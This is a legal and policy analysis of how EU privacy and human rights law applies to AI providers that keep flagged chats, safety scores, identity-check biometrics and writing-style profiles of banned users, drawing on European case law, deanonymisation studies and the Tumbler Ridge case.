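The most useful evidence for the two-year retention period would be a record of how often investigators open flagged conversations after three, six, twelve and eighteen months, and what this achieves. The need for old conversations may differ a good deal by type of misuse. Investigators of a state-backed hacking group may need them to link the group to a new campaign, so two years seems reasonable for confirmed cases of that kind. There seems to be much less reason to keep a request for a fake product review that long.

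### Seven years for a score

A score reveals much less than a conversation. Someone who stole the scores would learn nothing about a user's marriage, for example, and nobody could train a language model on them. In these respects, deleting the text and keeping the score is less intrusive than keeping the text.

But a score is also a judgment about a person, and it becomes harder to check once the text is deleted. If a provider uses both of Anthropic's maximums and receives a steady number of flags, five in seven of its stored scores will no longer have the text they were based on. The detector in the earlier hypothetical example wrongly flagged about 10,000 of every 10 million conversations and correctly flagged 95. At 10 million conversations a day, the provider would hold nearly 26 million scores after seven years. Fewer than 250,000 of them would be correct, and about 18 million would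 have no text to check them against.

The meaning of a score also changes when a provider replaces its classifier, which may happen several times in seven years. A high score from the first version may correspond to a low one from the last. Staff could run the new classifier on an old conversation only if the text had been kept, and would otherwise have to rely on the first result. Some labels are sensitive even without the text, since a score for self-harm suggests something about a person's health.

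The user may dispute the score, and the GDPR requires the company to be able to show that its data is accurate, which it cannot do if it has deleted the only evidence. The Strasbourg judges told the British government that whoever designs a store of records that nobody can check should not benefit from that difficulty, and the same principle seems to apply here.

Scores can also fall under the rules on automated decisions. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the second SCHUFA judgment, concerned SCHUFA's estimate of how likely a person is to meet future payments. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if banks give it a determining role in granting credit. The GDPR prohibits automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects,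 with some exceptions.

A safety score could qualify as an automated decision under the GDPR if staff close accounts mainly because of it. Losing a chatbot account may not be a significant enough effect for someone who uses it for recipes, but it could be for a programmer whose product depends on it. The threshold may not be very high. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a case in which a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the person may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A chatbot provider that no longer has the conversation could describe its classifier in general, but it could hardly explain why a user's question about a router scored so badly.

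Seven years is therefore the hardest of the three periods to justify. It might be justified for violations that a person has confirmed and recorded with reasons, because the user could contest those reasons. Deleting unreviewed scores along with the text looks safer, unless the provider can show that old scores have helped it find serious misuse.

### Minimum periods in the AI Act

A provider might argue that EU law sometimes requires long storage. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* reproduces the AI Act's rule that providers of high-risk AI systems must keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Companies that use such systems have a similar duty.

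These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. For systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing federation.

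Even then, the six-month minimum in Article 19 will be a weak argument for storing ordinary chats. A system is high-risk because of its intended use, such as selecting job applicants, and a general chatbot does not qualify merely because someone might misuse it. The European Commission's *Article 12* describes the logs as an automatic record of events that makes a system's operation traceable, which need not include every word a user typed. Article 19 also makes an exception where data protection law provides otherwise, so the six-month minimum cannot override storage limitation.

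### Recognising someone who returns

The need to recognise returning offenders is a better argument for long storage. A ban achieves little if the same person can open a new account, and the operator in Anthropic's chikungunya case returned within days.

To enforce a ban, a provider mainly needs payment details or another identifier, the date and the reason, all of which it can keep without the conversations. Keeping some old conversations in serious cases can still be justified, because they help identify a person who has changed their identifiers but reuses the same prompts. The provider could measure how long banned users wait before coming back. If nearly all return within three months, it has little reason to keep everyone's record for seven years, though a state-backed group willing to wait longer may justify an exception.

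*SCHUFA* suggests a further limit, since the judges wanted people who really had been insolvent to be able to start again. A student who uses a chatbot for a minor scam at 19 has a fair objection to the record being kept until he is 26. Someone who tried to make a pathogen would have a much weaker objection.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

Longer storage also gives other people more time to find a use for the data. In May 2025, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats users had asked it to remove. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but a district judge upheld it in June.

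The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September, though OpenAI had to keep logs it had already set aside. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The sample came from conversations that OpenAI had stored over roughly two years, so the case is not evidence against safety logs in particular. But the people who wrote the conversations had no part in the dispute and could not have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them. The preservation order did not cover customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI stored none of their conversations.

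The GDPR lets a company store personal data to meet a legal obligation only if that obligation comes from EU or member state law (Article 6(3)), so an American court order does not qualify. To keep a European user's chats under such an order, OpenAI would need another legal basis, probably its legitimate interest in obeying the court, which it would have to weigh against the user's rights. Article 48 also restricts handing personal data to foreign courts. OpenAI tells European users that it may keep data for as long as a lawful subpoena requires.

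OpenAI's policy also lets it transfer personal data to a successor company in a merger or bankruptcy. It may share data with authorities or "industry peers" if it decides, in its sole discretion, that someone has violated its terms. A provider cannot fully control such uses once it holds the text, so a court weighing a two-year retention period should count the risk of these new uses as part of the harm.

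## Faces, voices and writing style as identifiers

A provider that deletes a conversation may still be able to recognise the person who wrote it. It may hold her face from an identity check, her voice from a spoken chat, details of her phone, and enough of her writing to recognise her style. EU law protects some of this data far more strictly than the rest, and the strictest rules don't always cover the data that identifies her best.

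### What counts as biometric data

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing", relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allows or confirms that person's "unique identification". It gives facial images and fingerprint data as examples.

The first example is slightly misleading, because under the GDPR's preamble a photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. Usually, software measures the face and turns the measurements into a template, a set of numbers that it can compare with other templates.

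Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person, unless an exception applies. Under European regulators' 2020 guidelines on video cameras, Article 9 does not apply to a shop that estimates the age and sex of passers-by to choose an advertisement, because the shop does not identify anyone. If the shop stores templates to recognize returning customers, Article 9 applies from the start, even if the shop never learns their names. As with inferred sensitive data, a company then needs explicit consent or another of the article's exceptions, and legitimate interests are not enough.

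| What a provider may hold | Biometric data? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Face template from an identity check | Yes | Software made it to confirm who someone is |
| Selfie or photo on an identity document | Not by itself | Whether software extracts a template |
| Face in an uploaded image | Not by itself | The same; describing the picture is not enough |
| Voice recording | Not by itself | Whether software makes a voiceprint that singles out the speaker |
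| Typing rhythm | Only after analysis | Whether the pattern is distinctive enough to identify one user |
| Times of use and usual topics | Usually not | They rarely identify one person on their own |
| Writing-style profile | Unsettled | Whether it identifies people reliably enough |
| Device fingerprint | No | It describes a device |
| Name or passport number | No | It identifies someone directly, without measuring her |

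The entry on voices follows the wording of the GDPR. The regulators' 2021 guidelines on voice assistants call voice data inherently biometric, but they too apply Article 9 only where a company uses the voice to identify someone.

A device fingerprint is a combination of details, such as browser version, screen size and language settings, that can single out one phone or computer. OpenAI collects several such details from European users, including device identifiers, the operating system and the browser type. These details fall outside Article 4(14), but Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive may apply. It requires consent before a company reads information from someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested.

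A passport number identifies its holder with more certainty than most voiceprints, yet it is ordinary personal data. The difference in legal treatment makes some sense, because people can replace a passport but not their face.

### Identity and age checks

Suppose Anthropic asks the woman in Vienna to verify her identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users may get this request when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. She would photograph a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and might also have to take a live selfie. The images go to Persona, an identity-checking company in San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, software turns the selfie into a facial geometry template and matches it against the document.

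According to Anthropic's privacy policy, quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, these templates "may be considered 'biometric data' in some jurisdictions". They are biometric data in the EU, because the software creates them to confirm that the person holding the phone is the person pictured on the document.

Anthropic is the controller of this data, so it decides how long Persona keeps it. The company does not copy or store the images itself, but it can open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Its help page gives no retention period, and CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* points out that the July 2026 privacy policy gives none either. In another version of the help page, Anthropic states that Persona must delete the data within limits Anthropic has set, so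 limits presumably exist, but the page does not publish them. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, the September policy states that Persona keeps the data of Korean residents for three years. That figure appears only in the Korean addendum and may not apply in Europe.

Persona deletes the document or selfie used for an age check within seven days, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. In Italy age checks are compulsory, and OpenAI may restrict the accounts of people who miss the deadline. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, people whose accounts OpenAI has deactivated for this reason can recover them through another company, Stripe, but the page gives no deletion period for Stripe.

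An age check does not have to identify anyone. Anthropic uses Yoti for age checks, and SQ Magazine lists estimating age from a selfie among the available methods. If the software calculates an age and keeps no template, Article 9's rule on biometric data probably does not apply. OpenAI also predicts users' ages from their behaviour, including the general topics they discuss and the times of day when they use ChatGPT, without trying to identify them. A user can stop this prediction by verifying her age, but she may have to provide an image of her face.

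If a check uses a face template, the provider will usually need explicit consent. Consent is more convincingly free when the user loses little by refusing. An adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a teenager can decline the optional check and keep the account, with some restrictions. Outside Italy, a person who cannot take a selfie can use a document alone. Anthropic's page describes no way to pass an individual check without a government photo ID. A user who loses an important capability by refusing may not have consented freely.

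### Fingerprints, DNA and faces in court

The leading judgment on stored biometric data is *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). British police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of S., who was arrested at 11 and acquitted of attempted robbery, and of Michael Marper, whose harassment case prosecutors had dropped. The law let the police store such data indefinitely, whatever the suspect's age or the seriousness of the offence.

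The government pointed to thousands of matches between crime scenes and the profiles of people who had never been convicted. The seventeen Strasbourg judges accepted that the database helped the police, but the figures did not show how many convictions had depended on keeping innocent people's data permanently. The judges unanimously found a violation, criticising the "blanket and indiscriminate" power to retain the data. They also objected to the stigma of treating people presumed innocent like convicted offenders.

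This protection also covers people who have been convicted. Fergus Gaughran received a £50 fine and a driving ban for drink-driving in Northern Ireland, and the police kept his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely. The government argued that the more data it kept, the more crime it could prevent. In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), the judges replied that this argument would in practice justify storing information on the whole population. They found a violation because the police had ignored the seriousness of the offence and Gaughran had no real chance of a review.

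The judgment also matters for stored selfies, because the judges took into account that the police could apply facial recognition to Gaughran's photograph. A selfie that a provider keeps after an identity check may be only a picture now, but the provider can turn it into a biometric template at any time.

The Court of Justice has reached similar results under the directive on data processing by the police, which allows them to process biometric data only where "strictly necessary". In case C-205/21 (2023), a suspect in a Bulgarian tax fraud investigation refused to give the fingerprints, photograph and DNA that Bulgarian law required from everyone charged with an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. The Court held that the police must check in each case whether they strictly need the data, and whether some of it would be enough. Case C-118/22 (2024), the source of the duty of periodic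 review, concerned a person convicted of giving false testimony. Bulgarian police could keep the data until the person died, even after the conviction had been legally wiped out. The Court also required a right to deletion once the data was no longer necessary.

The police directive does not bind AI providers. But a provider that keeps biometric data on a banned user has a weaker justification than these police forces had, because the user has not been charged with or convicted of a crime.

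*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned the use of facial recognition to find a protester. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police identified him from pictures on Telegram and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration. The government did not clearly deny using facial recognition, and the Strasbourg judges concluded that the police had used it. The judges considered the technology particularly intrusive, especially when used live through cameras, and held that using it to find a peaceful protester could not be necessary in a democratic society.

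European courts allow some uses of biometrics. In Case C-61/22 (2024), a German citizen objected to giving the two fingerprints that an EU regulation requires on identity cards, along with a facial image. The Court of Justice held that the requirement was a justified limit on Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter because it made forgery and identity theft harder. A facial image alone would work less well, since faces change with age, illness or surgery. The judges also relied on the way the data is stored. The fingerprints stay on a chip in the holder's possession, and the issuing authority must delete its copy within 90 days. The Court declared the regulation invalid because lawmakers had used the wrong procedure, but left it in force so that the EU could replace it, which it did in 2025.

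An identity check that compares a selfie with a passport and deletes both within a week is fairly close to that case. A permanent collection of banned users' face templates would look more like the British database in *Marper*.

### Recognising an author

Researchers have long used writing style to identify who wrote a book or blog post. Prompts are harder to attribute because most are short and deal with a task. In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) tested whether prompts still reveal who wrote them. They took 20 opening prompts from each of 1,034 users in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations that distinguishes users by scrambled internet addresses. The median prompt had 98 characters.

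The best system identified the right author for 64.2% of the prompts, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. It relied mostly on vocabulary, and its accuracy fell to 42.9% when a program paraphrased the prompts.

This test assumed that the author was one of the 1,034 users. A provider usually doesn't know whether it has seen someone before, so it also has to reject strangers. Results were much weaker on that task. The best method recognised only 16.6% of known users when set to accept 1% of strangers by mistake, and 3.4% when set to accept 0.1%.

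*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) examined a more realistic case. Some services pass prompts on to AI companies without revealing who sent them, and the paper tested whether a company could still recognise its former users. The researchers used about 172,500 WildChat conversations from 25,357 users and about 4,000 conversations between 146 programmers and coding agents, comparing the most recent quarter of each collection with earlier conversations. With the matching threshold set so that 10% of strangers were wrongly accepted, they linked at least one conversation to the right person for up to about 10% of WildChat users and 50% to 75% of the programmers.

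The result for programmers is imprecise because only about 30 of them had earlier conversations to match. Programmers also tend to return to the same projects, which makes them easier to recognise.

The gap between 64% and 10% on WildChat comes partly from the harder task. Pham and colleagues also removed many near-identical prompts, whereas Patel and colleagues list no such filter. A user who pastes the same template every day is easy to identify for reasons that have little to do with style. The two studies also differ on whether rewriting helps. Pham and colleagues found that tools that remove names and flatten style barely reduced the number of people identified. But their measure counts someone as identified if any one of her conversations identifies her, so a tool has to disguise every conversation.

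Language models can also identify people from what they write about. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had models summarise people's posts, search for similar profiles and compare the best candidates. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, after removing names and links from the accounts. Out of about 89,000 candidates, the system found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles at a setting where 99% of its matches were correct. An older statistical method found 0.1%. These people had openly linked their accounts beforehand, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to hide.

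Another of their tests resembles the situation where a user abandons one account and opens another. The researchers split Reddit users' comments into two periods at least a year apart and searched for 5,000 people among 10,000 candidates. They matched about a third of the 5,000, and again 99% of the matches were correct.

Stored profiles make it much easier to identify an author from their writing. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked a system to list 20 possible authors of a news article. The list included the true author in 1.2% of cases when the system had only web search and the model's own knowledge, and in 78.1% when it had a database of authors and samples of their writing. Newer models are more capable than those tested, so a provider could probably do better now.

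### Logs without names

These results weaken the protection providers offer by removing names from conversations. Anthropic's training copies are de-identified, and OpenAI promises European users that it will not try to re-identify such data unless the law requires it. If the data were anonymous, the GDPR would not apply and the company could keep it forever. Whether it is anonymous depends, as with the coded comments in *EDPS v SRB*, on who has reasonable means of identifying the writer.

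The provider can often identify the writer of a nameless chat with a simple text search. If the woman in Vienna has kept the original chat in her history, a search would connect it with the nameless copy. If she has deleted it, the provider would need methods like those of Pham and colleagues, and could compare the copy with the rest of her account.

People outside the company can sometimes identify a writer too. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006, leaving out any in which people searched for their own names. The agent identified ten of the 40 people, and the researchers confirmed each one against public evidence. An average history would be less revealing, because the researchers had chosen ones that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. Lermen and colleagues believe they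 identified nine of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some details.

Most WildChat users were not identified, so these studies don't show that every log without names is personal data. But they make it hard for a company to treat a whole collection as anonymous just because it has deleted the account numbers. The company could test whether the logs are anonymous by trying to re-identify a sample of them. OpenAI's promise not to attempt re-identification is a useful safeguard, but the data is not anonymous if OpenAI could re-identify it. The promise also has an exception for legal requirements, so it might not apply in court proceedings.

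### A banned user who opens a new account

OpenAI already has a system that looks for banned users who return. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described it in a letter to Canada's AI minister after the attack in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had banned the perpetrator's account in June 2025, but the system missed a second account, which the company discovered only after the perpetrator's name became public. O'Leary does not explain in the letter what information the system uses.

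Suppose a provider uses writing style to recognise banned users who open new accounts. It bans a man who used its model to plan an attack, deletes most of his conversations and keeps a numerical profile of how he writes. It then compares the writing in every new account with his profile and those of other banned users.

Keeping a profile of a banned man's writing style interferes with his rights, and using it to find him if he returns also interferes with the rights of every new user, because the provider has to analyse their writing and compare it with the profile.

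The legal basis depends on whether a writing-style profile is biometric data. Writing is behaviour, and turning it into numbers is technical processing, so the remaining doubt is whether the profile allows unique identification. A provider could argue that a method which misses most people does not identify anyone uniquely. That argument weakens as the method improves, and a provider has little reason to use a method that works badly. A profile of what someone writes about, such as their job and home town, is easier to keep outside the definition, even though it may identify them better.

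If the profile is biometric, Article 9 is a serious obstacle for the provider. In their guidelines on cameras, the regulators concluded that a hotel that scans faces to greet important guests who have agreed to it would also need the consent of all the other guests it scans. In 2021 the Spanish data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning every shopper's face to find people whom courts had barred from its stores. The Danish authority relied on an exception in Danish law for substantial public interests when it allowed the football club Brøndby to scan for banned fans in 2019. An AI provider would need a similar law, or explicit consent from every new user.

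If the profile is not biometric, the provider can rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis. Keeping a dangerous person away from its own product is a legitimate aim because it is part of the provider's business. A company does not have to assess the essence of the right as a separate step.

Suitability is harder to show. In an invented example, a million people open accounts and 100 of them are banned users coming back. The table applies the error rates that Patel and colleagues measured. In the last row, the provider compares only accounts that a misuse classifier has already flagged. The classifier flags half of the returning users and 1% of everyone else.

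| Who is compared | Strangers wrongly accepted | Accounts analysed for style | Returning users found | Innocent users matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every new account | 1% | 1,000,000 | 17 | 10,000 |
| Every new account | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 2 | 100 |
| Flagged accounts only | 1% | 10,050 | 8 | 100 |

With the first setting, about one match in 600 is correct. These rates come from single prompts and about 830 stored profiles. Using several prompts from each account would probably improve them, while a longer list of banned users would produce more false matches.

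The method of Lermen and colleagues seems to do much better. They give a formula for the share of matches that are correct:

Share correct = pT ÷ (pT + pW + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of the people searched for who have a true match. Of those people, T is the share the system matches correctly, and W is the share it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of people without a true match whom the system matches anyway. The researchers estimate that when p is one in 10,000, as in this example, the system can still find 9% of the people who have a true match, with 90% of its matches correct. The provider would then find nine returning users and wrongly match one innocent person.

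For that to be true, F can be at most about one in a million, but the researchers tested only 5,000 people without a match. Even if the system had matched none of them, the true rate could be as high as three in 5,000, or 600 innocent people in this example. Their method also uses many comments from each person to summarise that person's interests, background and circumstances, so the provider would have to compile such summaries for a million other people to find a few banned users.

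A court would probably still call either method suitable, since it has accepted systems with high error rates when staff check the matches. Comparing every new account is much harder to defend as necessary. Payment details, telephone numbers and device identifiers may catch many returning users without analysing their writing, although a determined person can change all of these. The last row of the table shows a less intrusive way to use writing style. It leaves about 99% of new accounts unanalysed, and it finds four times as many banned users as the strictest setting applied to every new account, while matching no more innocent people.

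The balancing depends heavily on the reason for the ban. Searching for someone who planned an attack can justify some mistaken matches if a person checks each one before the provider closes an account, but searching for someone who sent spam can't. The provider would also have to consider that people who share a profession or a first language may write alike, so one banned user could bring repeated suspicion on a whole group. *Marper* and C-118/22 suggest that the profile needs an end date and regular reviews, and that the provider should delete it if the banned user wins an appeal. With those limits, a search among flagged accounts for people banned over serious violence could pass the test, provided the profile is not biometric data. A permanent comparison of every new user with everyone the provider has ever banned would very likely fail.

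## The final balance and the safeguards that affect it

In balancing, the last step of the test, a court decides whether the benefit of keeping conversations outweighs the harm to the people whose conversations are kept. A provider could lose at this step even after proving that its log helps to catch misuse and that no less intrusive method would work. The Court of Justice compares the seriousness of the interference with the importance of the aim. A company must make much the same comparison under the last condition of the legitimate interests test.

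Courts often decide the balance by looking at safeguards. Judges have no common unit for privacy and safety, but they can check whether rules stop staff from reading, sharing or keeping more than they need. Such rules also reduce the harm of keeping a log, because part of that harm is the risk that somebody will abuse it. However, this approach can make a doubtful programme look acceptable because its procedures are good.

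### Big Brother Watch

The European Court of Human Rights gave the fullest list of safeguards in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), civil liberties groups filed the complaints between 2013 and 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed British and American surveillance programmes. British intelligence services apparently intercepted everything sent over selected international communications links. A government minister signed the warrants, which set no limit on the number of messages.

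The Grand Chamber accepted bulk interception in principle, calling it vitally important for identifying threats to national security. States have a wide margin of appreciation in choosing such a system, but a narrower one in running it. The judges divided the process into four stages:

1. The services intercept communications and store them at first.
2. Software searches them, using selectors such as an email address or more complex queries.
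3. An analyst examines what the search has found.
4. The services keep the results, use them and may share them with others.

Article 8 of the Convention applies at every stage, but the intrusion grows with each one. Intercepting messages and immediately discarding some of them is not a particularly significant interference. The need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst reads the content or studies information about a particular person.

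The judges therefore required "end-to-end safeguards". The authorities must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, a body independent of the government must approve the operation at the outset, and independent bodies must supervise it and review it afterwards. National law must clearly define eight things:

- the grounds for authorising bulk interception
- the circumstances in which the services may intercept a person's communications
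- the procedure for authorisation
- the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
- the precautions for passing it to others
- the limits on interception and storage, and the rules on destruction
- independent supervision, with powers to deal with breaches
- independent review afterwards, also with such powers

Britain had some strong safeguards. A commissioner inspected the services' records, and anyone who suspected surveillance could complain to a tribunal that could see secret documents, award compensation and order the services to destroy their records. The judges still found a violation because the minister was not independent, warrant applications did not list the categories of search terms, and analysts could use search terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval.

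Critics thought the judgment too lenient. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) objected that the court no longer treated access to data as a separate interference. A separate opinion in the case argued that the eight criteria do not themselves set minimum conditions. A state could define its grounds for interception clearly but far too broadly.

An AI provider would find this judgment more useful than *SpaceNet*, because it allows a state to collect the content of messages from people under no suspicion. But the judgment concerns national security and similarly essential interests, and a company has no margin of appreciation. The British services also kept less content, because they immediately destroyed anything that matched no search term. Anthropic's 30-day log holds every conversation, flagged or not.

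The services did keep unmatched metadata for up to several months. The government argued that analysts had to piece together small items that looked harmless at first, and the judges accepted this. AI providers make the same argument about attacks split across many requests, so this passage may be their best support in the Strasbourg case law, even though it concerns metadata. The judges added that the government had to publish the storage periods, which it had disclosed only during the case.

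### Approval before access, and separate stores

In *Prokuratuur* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered who should approve access to stored data. An Estonian woman was appealing against a two-year prison sentence for theft, according to Agence Europe. Some of the evidence came from telephone records that investigators had obtained with the public prosecutor's permission.

The judges held that a court or an independent administrative body must approve such access beforehand. That body must be neutral and take no part in the investigation. Estonian prosecutors did not meet this requirement because they directed investigations and argued the case at trial, even though they also had to consider evidence in a suspect's favour. A later court review could not make up for the lack of independent prior approval, which is meant to prevent excessive access. In urgent cases the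 authorities may obtain access first, but the review must follow within a short time.

*Prokuratuur* concerns access by public authorities, so a court would probably not require an AI provider to get a judge's approval before its own reviewer opens a conversation. The provider could still have someone outside the investigating team approve access. *Big Brother Watch* accepts internal approval for searches aimed at a particular person, as long as someone checks the reasons separately and objectively.

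Three years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024) allowed a French authority to identify suspected file-sharers without prior approval in most cases. Copyright organisations collect the IP addresses, and the authority asks internet companies for the names behind them. The judges set four main conditions:

- The companies must keep names, IP addresses and other communications data in a "genuinely watertight separation".
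- Officials may use the data only to identify suspects and act against them, and may not track their browsing.
- If someone keeps infringing copyright, a court or independent body must approve before officials link the person's name to the titles of the shared works. Software alone cannot give this approval.
- An independent body must regularly check the system's security and how reliably it detects offences.

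La Quadrature du Net, the applicant in the case, objects in *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) that the ruling permits automated access on a mass scale, for petty purposes and without prior review by a court. That is a fair description of the first contacts with a suspect, since the judges required independent approval only for repeat cases.

An AI provider could adopt a similar design by storing names, safety scores and text separately, and showing reviewers the text without the name until somebody outside the review team approved linking them. The separation would be weaker if one company held all three and could reconnect them, as Anthropic may do with the text it uses to train its safety models. The independent check would be particularly valuable because an auditor would have to measure how many flags are wrong.

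### Checking the providers

The table compares these safeguards with what providers do. "Promised" means that the only evidence is the company's own statement.

| Safeguard | Nearest practice at AI providers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Independent approval of the whole programme | The company assesses the risks itself and sometimes has to consult a regulator | No real private equivalent |
| Independent approval before someone reads a conversation | A flag is enough at Anthropic | No private equivalent |
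| Human review before serious action | OpenAI staff reviewed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account before the ban | Documented in one case |
| A small group of approved reviewers | Anthropic, for business customers; OpenAI, for threats to others | Promised |
| A record of every access | Anthropic, for business customers | Promised; some customers can get their own audit logs |
| Separate stores | Anthropic removes user IDs before some training but may restore them | Promised in part |
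| Notice of a flag | None of the four providers promises it | Missing |
| Appeal to an independent body | Complaint to a data protection authority, or a court case | Documented in law |
| Independent supervision | Data protection authorities can investigate | Documented in law; no published audit of safety logs |

The GDPR has a weak form of approval at the outset. A company must assess high-risk processing before starting it, and must consult the regulator if the risk would remain high despite the company's safeguards. But the company makes that judgment itself, so it can avoid consultation by concluding that its safeguards are good enough.

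Access logs are useful only if someone outside the review team reads them. In June 2026 Anthropic offered eligible organisations audit logs of access and the option to manage their own encryption keys. A bank could use those logs to check part of Anthropic's promise, but an individual user has no comparable way to see whether anyone opened her conversation.

An independent complaints body can partly make up for the absence of notice. The Strasbourg judges accept that a state need not notify people if anyone who suspects surveillance can go to an independent body with binding powers. A data protection authority can fill much of that role, since users can complain without first proving that someone read their chats. The authority can also demand records and order deletion, but only through a formal procedure, and the Data Protection Commission keeps its voluntary supervision of AI products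 separate from its inquiries.

### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

In September 2026, the technology site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers. Constantin (2026) summarises the findings in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. The contractors do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows how the person has used the chatbot before and where they may live. OpenAI says a filter first removes personal information, but acknowledges on its page about it that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers.

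This work, called Project Lily, concerned the quality of the model's answers, not safety, so it isn't evidence that safety teams are larger than the companies say. But it does mean users can't assume that few people will read their chats just because the safety team is small. Under the reasoning in *Big Brother Watch*, human reading adds to the intrusion whatever its purpose, and rating answers is a much weaker justification than investigating a threat to life.

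404 Media also asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their conversations. OpenAI did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that people review conversations from users who turn on the relevant setting, and said that it removes account identifiers first.

### The duty to protect life and children

The people whom monitoring could protect also have rights, and Article 2 of the Convention protects their lives. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the Strasbourg Court held that the authorities breach Article 2 if they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from a private attacker and fail to take reasonable steps within their powers. The case arose after a London teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot and wounded him and killed his father in 1988. The Court found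 no breach because the family had not shown that the police should have recognised such a risk in time.

In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), police had learned of a student's online posts about shooting and interviewed him, but let him keep his gun. The next day he killed ten people in a shooting at his college in Kauhajoki. The judges found a violation because taking the gun away as a precaution would have been reasonable and would have burdened the student little, even though they did not think the police should have foreseen an immediate attack. A warning sign that is too weak to justify an arrest can therefore still call for a milder step.

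Confidentiality can also leave a victim without protection. In 1999 somebody posted an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old Finnish boy, claiming that he wanted an intimate relationship. It included his telephone number and a link to his picture. The internet company refused to identify whoever posted it, and Finnish law did not let the courts compel it to. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the Strasbourg Court held that Finland had violated the boy's right to private life by leaving him no effective way to have the offender identified and prosecuted.

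These duties bind states. None of the three judgments required a company to store everyone's messages, and *K.U.* mainly supports keeping enough information to identify an account and disclosing it under proper legal control. A provider can still rely on the safety of potential victims, since the legitimate interests test includes the interests of third parties. The weight of that interest depends on how likely the harm is. Immediate danger to a named person outweighs almost any interest in confidentiality, but the possibility that one user among millions will become violent is a much weaker justification for reading everyone's chats.

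### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that she then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. According to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), its abuse detection had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", and the company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). O'Leary writes that reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a report.

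The law firm Edelson, which is openly critical of OpenAI, gives a less orderly account in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. The firm says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police, but that leadership decided against it. It also quotes OpenAI's concern that reporting users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

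The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, says she kept using "various accounts", but OpenAI has acknowledged only one other account.

OpenAI seems to have begun loosening its reporting criteria before the attack, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of planned violence before the company reports them. O'Leary writes that under the new rules OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds its software uses.

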